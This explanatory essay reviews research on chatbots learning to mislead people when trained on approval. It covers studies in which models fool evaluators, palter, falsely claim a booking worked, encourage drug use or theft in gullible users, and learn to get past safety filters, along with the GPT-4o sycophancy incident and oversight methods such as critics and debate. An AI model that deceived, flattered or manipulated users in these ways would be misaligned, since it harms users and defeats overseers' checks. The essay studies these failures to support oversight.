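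The criticism of the programming task is milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and were cut off during training, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. In an online copy of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

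### The reply, and what is left

In a reply included in the same copy, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim and say that flawed supervision was the point of the experiment. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text, and they never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They also say that cutting stories short in this way is common in popular training software, and that many companies, unlike the largest developers, can't afford to train on long texts.

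This is partly convincing, because real raters do skip the reading, as the 2019 contractors seem to have done with summaries. But a rater with three minutes and the passage can look up a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the debate research that inspired this design had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model that answers the question.

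Chandna and colleagues also complain that the original paper never mentions these choices, which is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists what the reward models received and the passage isn't on the list. But a reader would have to notice the omission, and the same list also leaves the passage out of the trained model's inputs, although that model did receive the opening of each story. The paper describes its method as standard and contrasts it with experiments that use rewards designed to be hacked. Most readers would not have guessed that the reward model was judging answers about a passage it hadn't been given.

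I would still keep the human results. Forty-five people judged real outputs against gold labels, and their false positive rates rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. They had the passage or could run the code, so the flaws in training don't invalidate their verdicts. The experiment shows that a model can become better at fooling people without anyone asking it to, when training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are right. The reading task doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because most developers wouldn't knowingly withhold the source passage from both the model and the judge during training.

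The programming result is more robust, since most problem descriptions were complete and the reward resembled how people check code. But the reward used no human ratings, so the result is better evidence about weak automatic tests that resemble human checking than about RLHF in the usual sense.

The obvious next experiment is to give the model and the judge the full story, keep everything else fixed, and measure people's false positive rate before and after training. No published replication seems to have done this. One reader of the critique had an AI model search the original code and reported a few more possible bugs in the training algorithm, but hadn't checked them.

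### A shopping assistant that has the facts

Another experiment avoids one of these objections because its model was often given the relevant fact. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true. The paper studies an assistant that helps a customer choose between three products. The customer can see the prices but not the features, and asks about one feature, such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

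The researchers varied the assistant's data on the cheapest product so that the feature was present, absent or not specified. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training to satisfy the customer.

| Feature in the assistant's data | Claimed before training | Claimed after training |
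|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the assistant had information that the product lacked the feature, but still claimed in about two thirds of cases that the product had it. Missing facts can't explain this, though they can explain the reading results.

Liang and colleagues also tried to measure whether the model's claims still followed its own beliefs. They asked it the same thing as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. They set y to 1 if the assistant claimed the statement was true and to 0 if it claimed the statement was false. The "Bullshit Index" is

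BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly, and an index of 1 means that they are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend entirely on its beliefs. For example, suppose a model is certain whether each feature is present, half of the features are present, and it claims all of those. If it also claims 12% of the absent features, the index is about 0.11. If it claims 68% of them, the index is about 0.56.

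In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after training. The model's multiple-choice answers still tracked the facts fairly well, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it. The probability of a multiple-choice answer is a rough measure of belief, but the conclusion fits the table, since the model had the data in both cases.

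Other forms of misleading language also became more common. The largest rise was in paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A check that looks only for false statements would miss it. Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers estimated that it reduced the value of a customer's decision by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 points after, on a scale where a suitable purchase at the best price is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1.

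These labels are less reliable than the figures in the table. An AI judge applied them, and when Liang and colleagues asked people to label the same way, the people agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The AI judge matched the people's majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios outside the shop, the increases after training were much smaller, at 8 to 10%. Instructions alone could have a larger effect. Telling GPT-4o-mini to serve both the user's and a company's interests raised its unsupported claims by 26.1%.

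### Whose approval trained the assistant

The more serious limitation is that no person rated anything during training. The models came from an earlier project, which *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer. It compared pairs of conversations and chose the one it preferred, without information on whether the product had the feature. The experiment therefore shows the effect of optimising for a simulated customer's first impression.

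It also concentrates on a case where the customer can't check any feature until after the purchase, so a false "yes" and a true "yes" look the same. Some shopping is like this, but a chatbot's training normally includes many questions whose answers raters can check. Other tests suggest the damage didn't spread far. On a general benchmark, the trained model's average score for avoiding hallucination fell from 0.44 to 0.43.

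A later test with human participants supports the idea that first impressions were misleading. Liang and colleagues had 200 participants shop with one of two assistants. Those who used the assistant trained on first impressions gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation, but 2.65 after they learned whether the product met their requirements. They wanted to return 64% of their purchases.

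The other assistant had learned from ratings given after a simulated outcome. People rated it 3.69 at first and 3.71 after they learned the result, and regretted 23% of purchases. So people at first rated the two assistants almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. But the researchers didn't include the model as it was before training, so the human test can't show that training on first impressions made the advice worse than before. Simulated purchases did lose value as that training went on.

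### Training a model to persuade

Approval and persuasion are different targets, because a reader can like an argument without changing their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models directly for persuasion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In three experiments, almost 77,000 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far the participants' opinions moved. One training method used a reward model to predict how persuasive each possible reply would be, and the system then sent the reply with the highest prediction.

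Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Making the models larger or tailoring their arguments to the individual had smaller effects. The researchers also checked 466,769 claims from the conversations for accuracy. Where training or instructions made a model more persuasive, its claims also became less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods worked mainly by getting models to produce a lot of information, so the false claims weren't necessarily what persuaded people. A model that has to keep supplying facts may run short of relevant true ones and start including doubtful ones. People seem to respond to the quantity, much as PRISM's participants took longer answers to be more factual.

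Developers don't reward ordinary chatbots for changing people's politics, so the size of these effects won't carry over to them. But the direction supports Wen and colleagues' worry. The models' accuracy fell because the reward didn't depend on it, even though nobody rewarded them for saying false things.

### Plausible errors without any raters

Language models made convincing mistakes before anyone trained them on ratings, so training on approval can't be the whole explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, and persist because of how developers grade models afterwards.

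The first half of the argument is that a model that can't reliably tell true statements of some kind from false ones can't reliably produce only true ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the rate at which a model produces false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is true. The problem is worst for arbitrary facts. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen it once or never has little basis for getting it right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors will look plausible because the model has learned what birthdays look like.

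The second half is about incentives. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure then expects 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold c, and subtracting c/(1 − c) points for a wrong answer. With confidence p, the expected score from answering is

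p − (1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

This is above zero only when p is greater than c. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a mistake is three points, so answering with 60% confidence has an expected score of −0.6 points.

This explains much that the approval account doesn't, including errors in models never trained on ratings. It also implies that gold labels alone won't teach a model to answer "I don't know." It fits the reading experiment well, which is awkward for the approval account. The model in that experiment couldn't abstain and usually didn't have the text that would have settled the question, so it had to guess.

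But it doesn't explain why people accepted more wrong answers after training. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, the false positive rate rose much more when the reward was imperfect than when it came from gold labels. A model can learn to make plausible guesses in pretraining, then learn to defend them better when it is rewarded for convincing arguments, even if it guesses no more often.

The shopping assistant shows how approval can create an incentive to guess even when no benchmark is involved. When its data didn't specify the feature, the assistant said so 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards. Better benchmark scoring wouldn't have prevented this drop, because the reward came from a simulated customer who preferred to hear "yes".

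## From 2024: what happens when users' own ratings steer a chatbot

The shopping assistant learned from a language model that played the customer. Real users rate chatbots too, and their ratings are useful to developers because they are free, plentiful and come from the people the product is for. But users usually rate advice about their own lives before they have tried it.

The model also has more information about a user than about a paid rater. A paid rater is normally a stranger, so training can only teach the model what pleases raters on average. A user writes the question and often includes personal details. Some users reward frank advice and others reward encouragement, and a model trained on their votes could learn to treat them differently.

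### Simulated users and the replies they rewarded

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by having language models play the users and rate the chatbot's replies. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and they placed it in four kinds of conversation. They repeatedly trained it to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, collecting new conversations with the updated model each time.

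| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about a booking error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
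| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except for some about risky choices. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the model's safety training discouraged such replies and the model could discover them only through random variation in what it wrote. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

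The booking conversations resemble the earlier example of the hidden error message. The booking tool failed, and users couldn't see the failure. They tended to give an honest report of it a thumbs-down.

All the votes came from simulated users, and the researchers' instructions shaped what those users liked. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up for risky choices was unrealistic, because users who took the risk always had a good experience. The experiment therefore shows how votes like these affect a chatbot's training, but not how many real users would vote this way.

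### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

Most people who tell a chatbot that they are tempted by drugs probably don't want it to encourage them. The researchers therefore divided the simulated users of the therapy chats into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short background, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

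Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to the rest. This also happened when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible, so any reliable difference between the groups seems to be enough.

A hypothetical example shows why the sensible 98% don't prevent this. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users give sound advice a thumbs-up 90% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other 20 give sound advice a thumbs-up 20% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns 886 thumbs-ups on average, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 116. Giving sound advice to the 980 and harmful encouragement to the 20 earns 900. If the model can tell the groups apart, the majority's votes have little influence on how it treats the minority. Approval is only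 1.4 percentage points higher than with sound advice for everyone, so a developer who watches the average would hardly notice.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's background. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reaches an answer, so this is weak evidence about intent. It does suggest that asking such a model to reason first won't stop it from giving harmful advice.

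### Safeguards that failed

One safeguard was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. The model was still nearly as harmful in the therapy chats, but it scored better on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

The tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. This isn't surprising, since the test questions lacked the kind of background that brought out the harmful replies.

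The other safeguard had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before the model learned from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked well in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model learned from the borderline ones that remained and still went on to write plainly harmful replies.

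In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about whether the booking had worked, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all. In one example from the paper, the assistant asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in this weather. The question contains nothing false, so a filter has little basis for flagging it unless it accounts for the failed booking.

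The results may partly carry over to paid raters, who also miss things. But Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case involved real users. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's statement of 2 May, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

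The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, changes involving ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the votes probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

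A modest change in the weights of two rewards can have a large effect. In an invented example, the main reward scores a frank reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the reward based on votes scores the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the votes have 20%, the frank reply leads by 0.14 points. If the split is 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02. If the two replies began equally likely and β is 0.05, the optimal policy gives the frank reply 94% of the time under the first weights and 40% under the second.

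OpenAI's evaluations before the release generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the checks required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

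The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Thumbs-up votes had helped train the model, and similar votes then helped decide whether to release it. User feedback still had some use as one of the signals the company monitored over the weekend, when far more people were using the new version.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good.
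- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks and give hands-on testing more weight.
- It planned an optional early-testing phase and would publish known limitations with each update.

In its first statement, a few days earlier, OpenAI had also said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight and let users choose between several default personalities. Measuring long-term satisfaction should expose advice that goes visibly wrong, but satisfaction is still a form of approval. Letting users choose a personality might even make things worse for those who pick a flattering one.

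### What OpenAI's account leaves open

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the votes caused the sycophancy. The company gave no figures for how sycophantic the two versions were, and it didn't report training the same update without the new reward. It called its explanation an "early assessment".

The two statements also leave some doubt about how new the use of votes was. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as part of how it teaches its models in general. In the second, it says this update introduced an additional reward based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the votes in some other way, but it doesn't describe that earlier use.

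The episode is better evidence about testing than about training. Regardless of what made the model sycophantic, the company gave early users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts, then withdrew the version within days.

### Advice about personal conflicts

OpenAI wrote that the episode had made it recognise how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied such advice in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They measured how often models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, which is different from agreeing with a factual claim. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user but still flatters them.

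| Requests | Models endorsed the action | People endorsed the action |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 47% | not given |

The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart measures the gap for general advice from the human rate of 39%. The 87% in the table is based on this reading. Lee (2026) reads the figure the same way in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean essay on the study, and cites a newspaper report that the most agreeable model endorsed 94% of actions, 55 points more than people.

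People's answers in the first row came from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies, according to a preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the people were not a random sample. In the second row, people's rate is zero only because the researchers chose posts where the community had blamed the poster.

The percentages for general advice and harmful actions also leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, that left 885 replies to the general requests and 1,432 to the statements about harmful actions. A rate of 47% therefore means that the model clearly endorsed about one in ten of all the harmful actions, which is still bad but much less alarming than nearly half. According to the preprint, counting implicit approval as well gave similar results.

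Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the endorsing version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

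| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Own conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the endorsing version more. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but it affected their judgement just as much. The effect was also the same whether the tone was warm or neutral.

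People had a moderate preference for endorsement, amounting to about half a point in rated quality in the live chats. Strong optimisation can still turn a preference of that size into consistent behaviour in a chatbot, as with the two loan answers.

The experiments had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval. In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Lee (2026) describes a smaller experiment by Hall and Hart that added an ordinary chatbot to the comparison. Its 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular model without special instructions. They liked the validating chatbot more, but felt they learned more from the challenging one and wrote longer replies to it. The ordinary chatbot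 had much the same effects as the validating one.

### Approval without an answer key

Someone can settle the question about the two loans with the contracts and a calculator, but there is no comparable way to settle whether a person owes their sister an apology. Cheng and colleagues used the Reddit community's verdict as a standard, which is useful because its members have no stake in the quarrel. But that verdict is also a human judgement, and the members may share a bias. Participants' own conflicts had no outside verdict, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been right.

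This makes errors harder to measure as well as to notice. A developer can't calculate a false positive rate without knowing which answers are wrong. Shapira and colleagues' proposed penalty for agreement applies only when the user is mistaken, so the developer would need to know that too.

Users' votes are also more likely to be biased when they ask about a quarrel, because a reply that wrongly excuses them is nearly always nicer to read than an accurate one. A borrower usually doesn't care emotionally which loan is cheaper, so the true answer has a fair chance of pleasing them. This difference fits the earlier finding that Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement more strongly when a user's moral or personal claim was invalid than they did overall.

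The model also has only the user's account. If a user describes a dispute with their sister but leaves out what they said to her, even a frank adviser may take the user's side, and nobody reading the conversation could call that sycophantic.

Asking for a rating after the outcome is known would help less here than it did with the shopping assistant, because a customer eventually finds out that the television doesn't have 8K resolution, while someone who never apologised doesn't find out how the apology would have gone.

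### Thumbs-up votes in real conversations

Anthropic has records of how people voted on real conversations with Claude, its chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act against their own values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. Typical problems included Claude agreeing that a user was the victim of an elaborate conspiracy, or writing every message a user sent to a romantic partner.

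The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems than to rated conversations in general. This was true in every subject area.

A conversation can carry a risk without causing harm, and someone who needed help with a difficult message may have had good reason to be pleased. The few conversations in which harm seems to have happened are more informative. Users who had come to believe something false still gave thumbs-ups at a higher rate than average, but the rate was well below average among users who had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values. Many of these users regretted what they had done, and some said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent.

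One would expect this if people vote against only the harm they notice. But part of the difference follows from the method, because the classifier used regret as one sign of harmful actions. Users also voted on whole conversations, and there is no record of how they would have rated a franker reply. People who vote may differ from those who don't.

Users' votes don't necessarily determine what a model learns, so the study also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 create 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out problematic replies. They generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and applied best-of-N selection with the reward model. Stronger selection barely changed the share of problematic replies, so the reward model didn't favour them as strongly as users' votes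 would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

### Newer models

The *Science* study tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, among others. Their developers have since replaced these models, so the study's percentages may not apply to current chatbots. More recent evidence is more limited. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* mentions a report by UNESCO and University College London, which found that many models state climate facts correctly but quickly abandon them when a user objects.

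The same article describes a journalist's attempt to argue with free chatbots about the climate. ChatGPT called some of his false claims partly right but kept its answers in line with the scientific consensus. When he switched to emotional appeals and threatened to delete his account, it apologised for having been "too defensive". This is only one person's informal test, but it shows how a model can keep to the facts while flattering the user, and so would score well on a test that checks only the facts.

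Sycophancy may be fairly easy to reduce. Lee reports that in a Georgia Tech simulation, a single instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%. But a developer who used thumbs-up votes to compare the chatbot with and without the instruction might well conclude that the instruction had made it worse.

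## From 2018: methods that help evaluators, and how they did in tests

When developers can't rely on people's first reaction to an answer, they can help evaluators, train models to write answers that are easier to check, or base the reward on something better than a first impression. To be useful for training, any of these methods has to widen the gap between the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. The wider that gap, the more approval rises when a model becomes more accurate.

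### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a language model that reads an answer and lists its faults. Confirming an error that someone has pointed out should be easier than finding it. If a critic raises early repayment as an objection to the tidy loan answer, a rater who has never thought about early repayment can confirm the objection by looking in the contract.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model on people's written criticisms of summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries of fairly long texts, either alone or with eight criticisms from the model. With help, they found about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. When the model had written the summaries itself, labellers found something to criticise in 54% of them without help and 78% with it, and the average rating was 5.6 out of 7 without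 help and 4.9 with it.

To check whether people had found more flaws only because they accepted bad criticisms, the researchers asked some labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The summaries' writers considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so help hardly changed the proportion of bad criticisms. But labellers with help made more criticisms, and by these figures the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

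A critic can also fail by not mentioning a flaw. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could detect that a summary was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw to a person. Models were better at detecting flaws, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms. This is a milder version of the guarded diamond problem, in which the system has information that its owner never receives.

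### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained with RLHF to criticise code. Using RLHF could have reproduced the original problem in the critic, because raters who miss bugs in a program may also approve of a criticism that describes a bug that isn't there.

As a remedy, contractors planted subtle bugs in code from ChatGPT and wrote down what they had done. When they then rated criticisms of that code, they knew of at least one real error in it, so they had something close to a known correct answer to check the criticisms against. Critic models trained without the planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

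CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the group of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the models' criticisms to the human ones 63% of the time. But a human rater had already caught each of those errors, so that test gives little evidence about the errors people usually miss.

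The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints. The table compares the three ways of reviewing code that contained ChatGPT's own errors.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People using CriticGPT often deleted its comments, which is probably why they and CriticGPT together made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. Longer lists of criticisms included more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

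They also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism and agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, a second rater marked down a "flawless" answer that heavily only 6% of the time.

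These figures suggest that the first raters missed many real problems, but they exaggerate how much the critic helped. The 24% comes only from answers the critic picked out, while the 6% comes from a separate check that didn't select answers this way. Persuasive criticism may also have swayed some reviewers, and there was no answer key to check their judgments against.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with the critic's help, because the experiment would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics could add their own biases. If a critic made the same false complaint about many programs and raters believed it, the reward model would learn to penalize code for the same supposed fault.

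### The case for debate

When a lone critic makes a false complaint, no one rebuts it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, with training rewarding the winner. They expected that sustaining a lie would be harder than refuting one.

Suppose a claim depends on ten supporting claims, each of these depends on ten more, and each of those depends on ten simple facts. A judge working alone would have to check 1,000 facts. In a debate, if the main claim is false, at least one of its ten supporting claims must be false, and the opponent can choose that one. The first debater must then defend it with ten further claims, at least one of which is false, and the opponent chooses again. After three choices, only one fact is in dispute, and the judge can check it.

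### Debates with human judges

The main human trials used hard reading questions about stories. Wen and colleagues later used the same kind to study U-Sophistry. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments. Judges with limited time were about as accurate with the arguments as without them.

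Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotations they chose. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after "consultancy", in which they talked to a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time.

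Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. The researchers also made the models more persuasive, without telling them which answers were true. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. So rewarding persuasion may do much less harm, and could even help, when an equally capable opponent can reply.

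In the two successful trials, the debaters had read the story and the judges hadn't, and the judges could trust that the quotations were genuine. An honest debater could therefore often win by quoting the right sentence. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, point out that debaters in such tests have more information than the judge, which is different from being more capable. A judge who can't follow an advanced proof gets little help from an accurate quotation of it.

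The comparison with consultancy also favours debate, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which a real chatbot doesn't do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest comparing debate with open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whatever answer it would normally give. They knew of no published test in which a method of this kind had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser. They cite an experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which the judges were weak language models. Debate had no consistent overall advantage, but the judges did better with it when the model they were checking was wrong.

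*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which the judges already had opinions. Debate between two AI systems improved their accuracy by about 10% compared with a single AI adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics who had started out wrong.

### When nobody can find the flaw

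The example with 1,000 facts assumes that the honest debater can tell which of the supporting claims is false. Barnes and Christiano questioned this assumption in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after watching people debate difficult questions. They found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, and exactly one of them is wrong. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong, because each one looks fine and has a 99% chance of being correct. If they challenge one at random, they will almost certainly pick a correct step and lose. The dishonest debater can win this way without knowing where the mistake is. The judge can't treat every long argument as suspicious, because some true conclusions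 also need 100 steps.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose different rules. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then disputes one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. In the example, the estimator could honestly give every step a 99% probability.

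The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent uses. The main assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of an argument's steps don't change the probability of its conclusion much. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be correct isn't stable. If the steps are independent, lowering each one's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's from 100% to 37%. The new rules therefore avoid the problem only for questions that have a more robust argument, and some important questions may not have one. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters and hasn't been tested in a human trial like those above.

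### Helpers who make a wrong answer more convincing

Judges in most debate trials don't know which answer the model itself would give, but an evaluator checking a chatbot usually does and may start out believing that answer. Recchia and colleagues tested whether help still works in that situation, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

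In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot, and could then change their answers. Half first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, but participants would have done slightly better by accepting the AI's answer every time. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments made no significant difference in the planned analysis.

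The second study gave people much more time and better pay. After seeing an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, 106 freelancers researched each of 48 questions online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be useful, so a better list might have helped.

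The freelancers' research made them more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when it was wrong. The same happened with a second wave of participants, who earned $15 extra for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. A long wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone checking it will find plenty of evidence that seems to support it.

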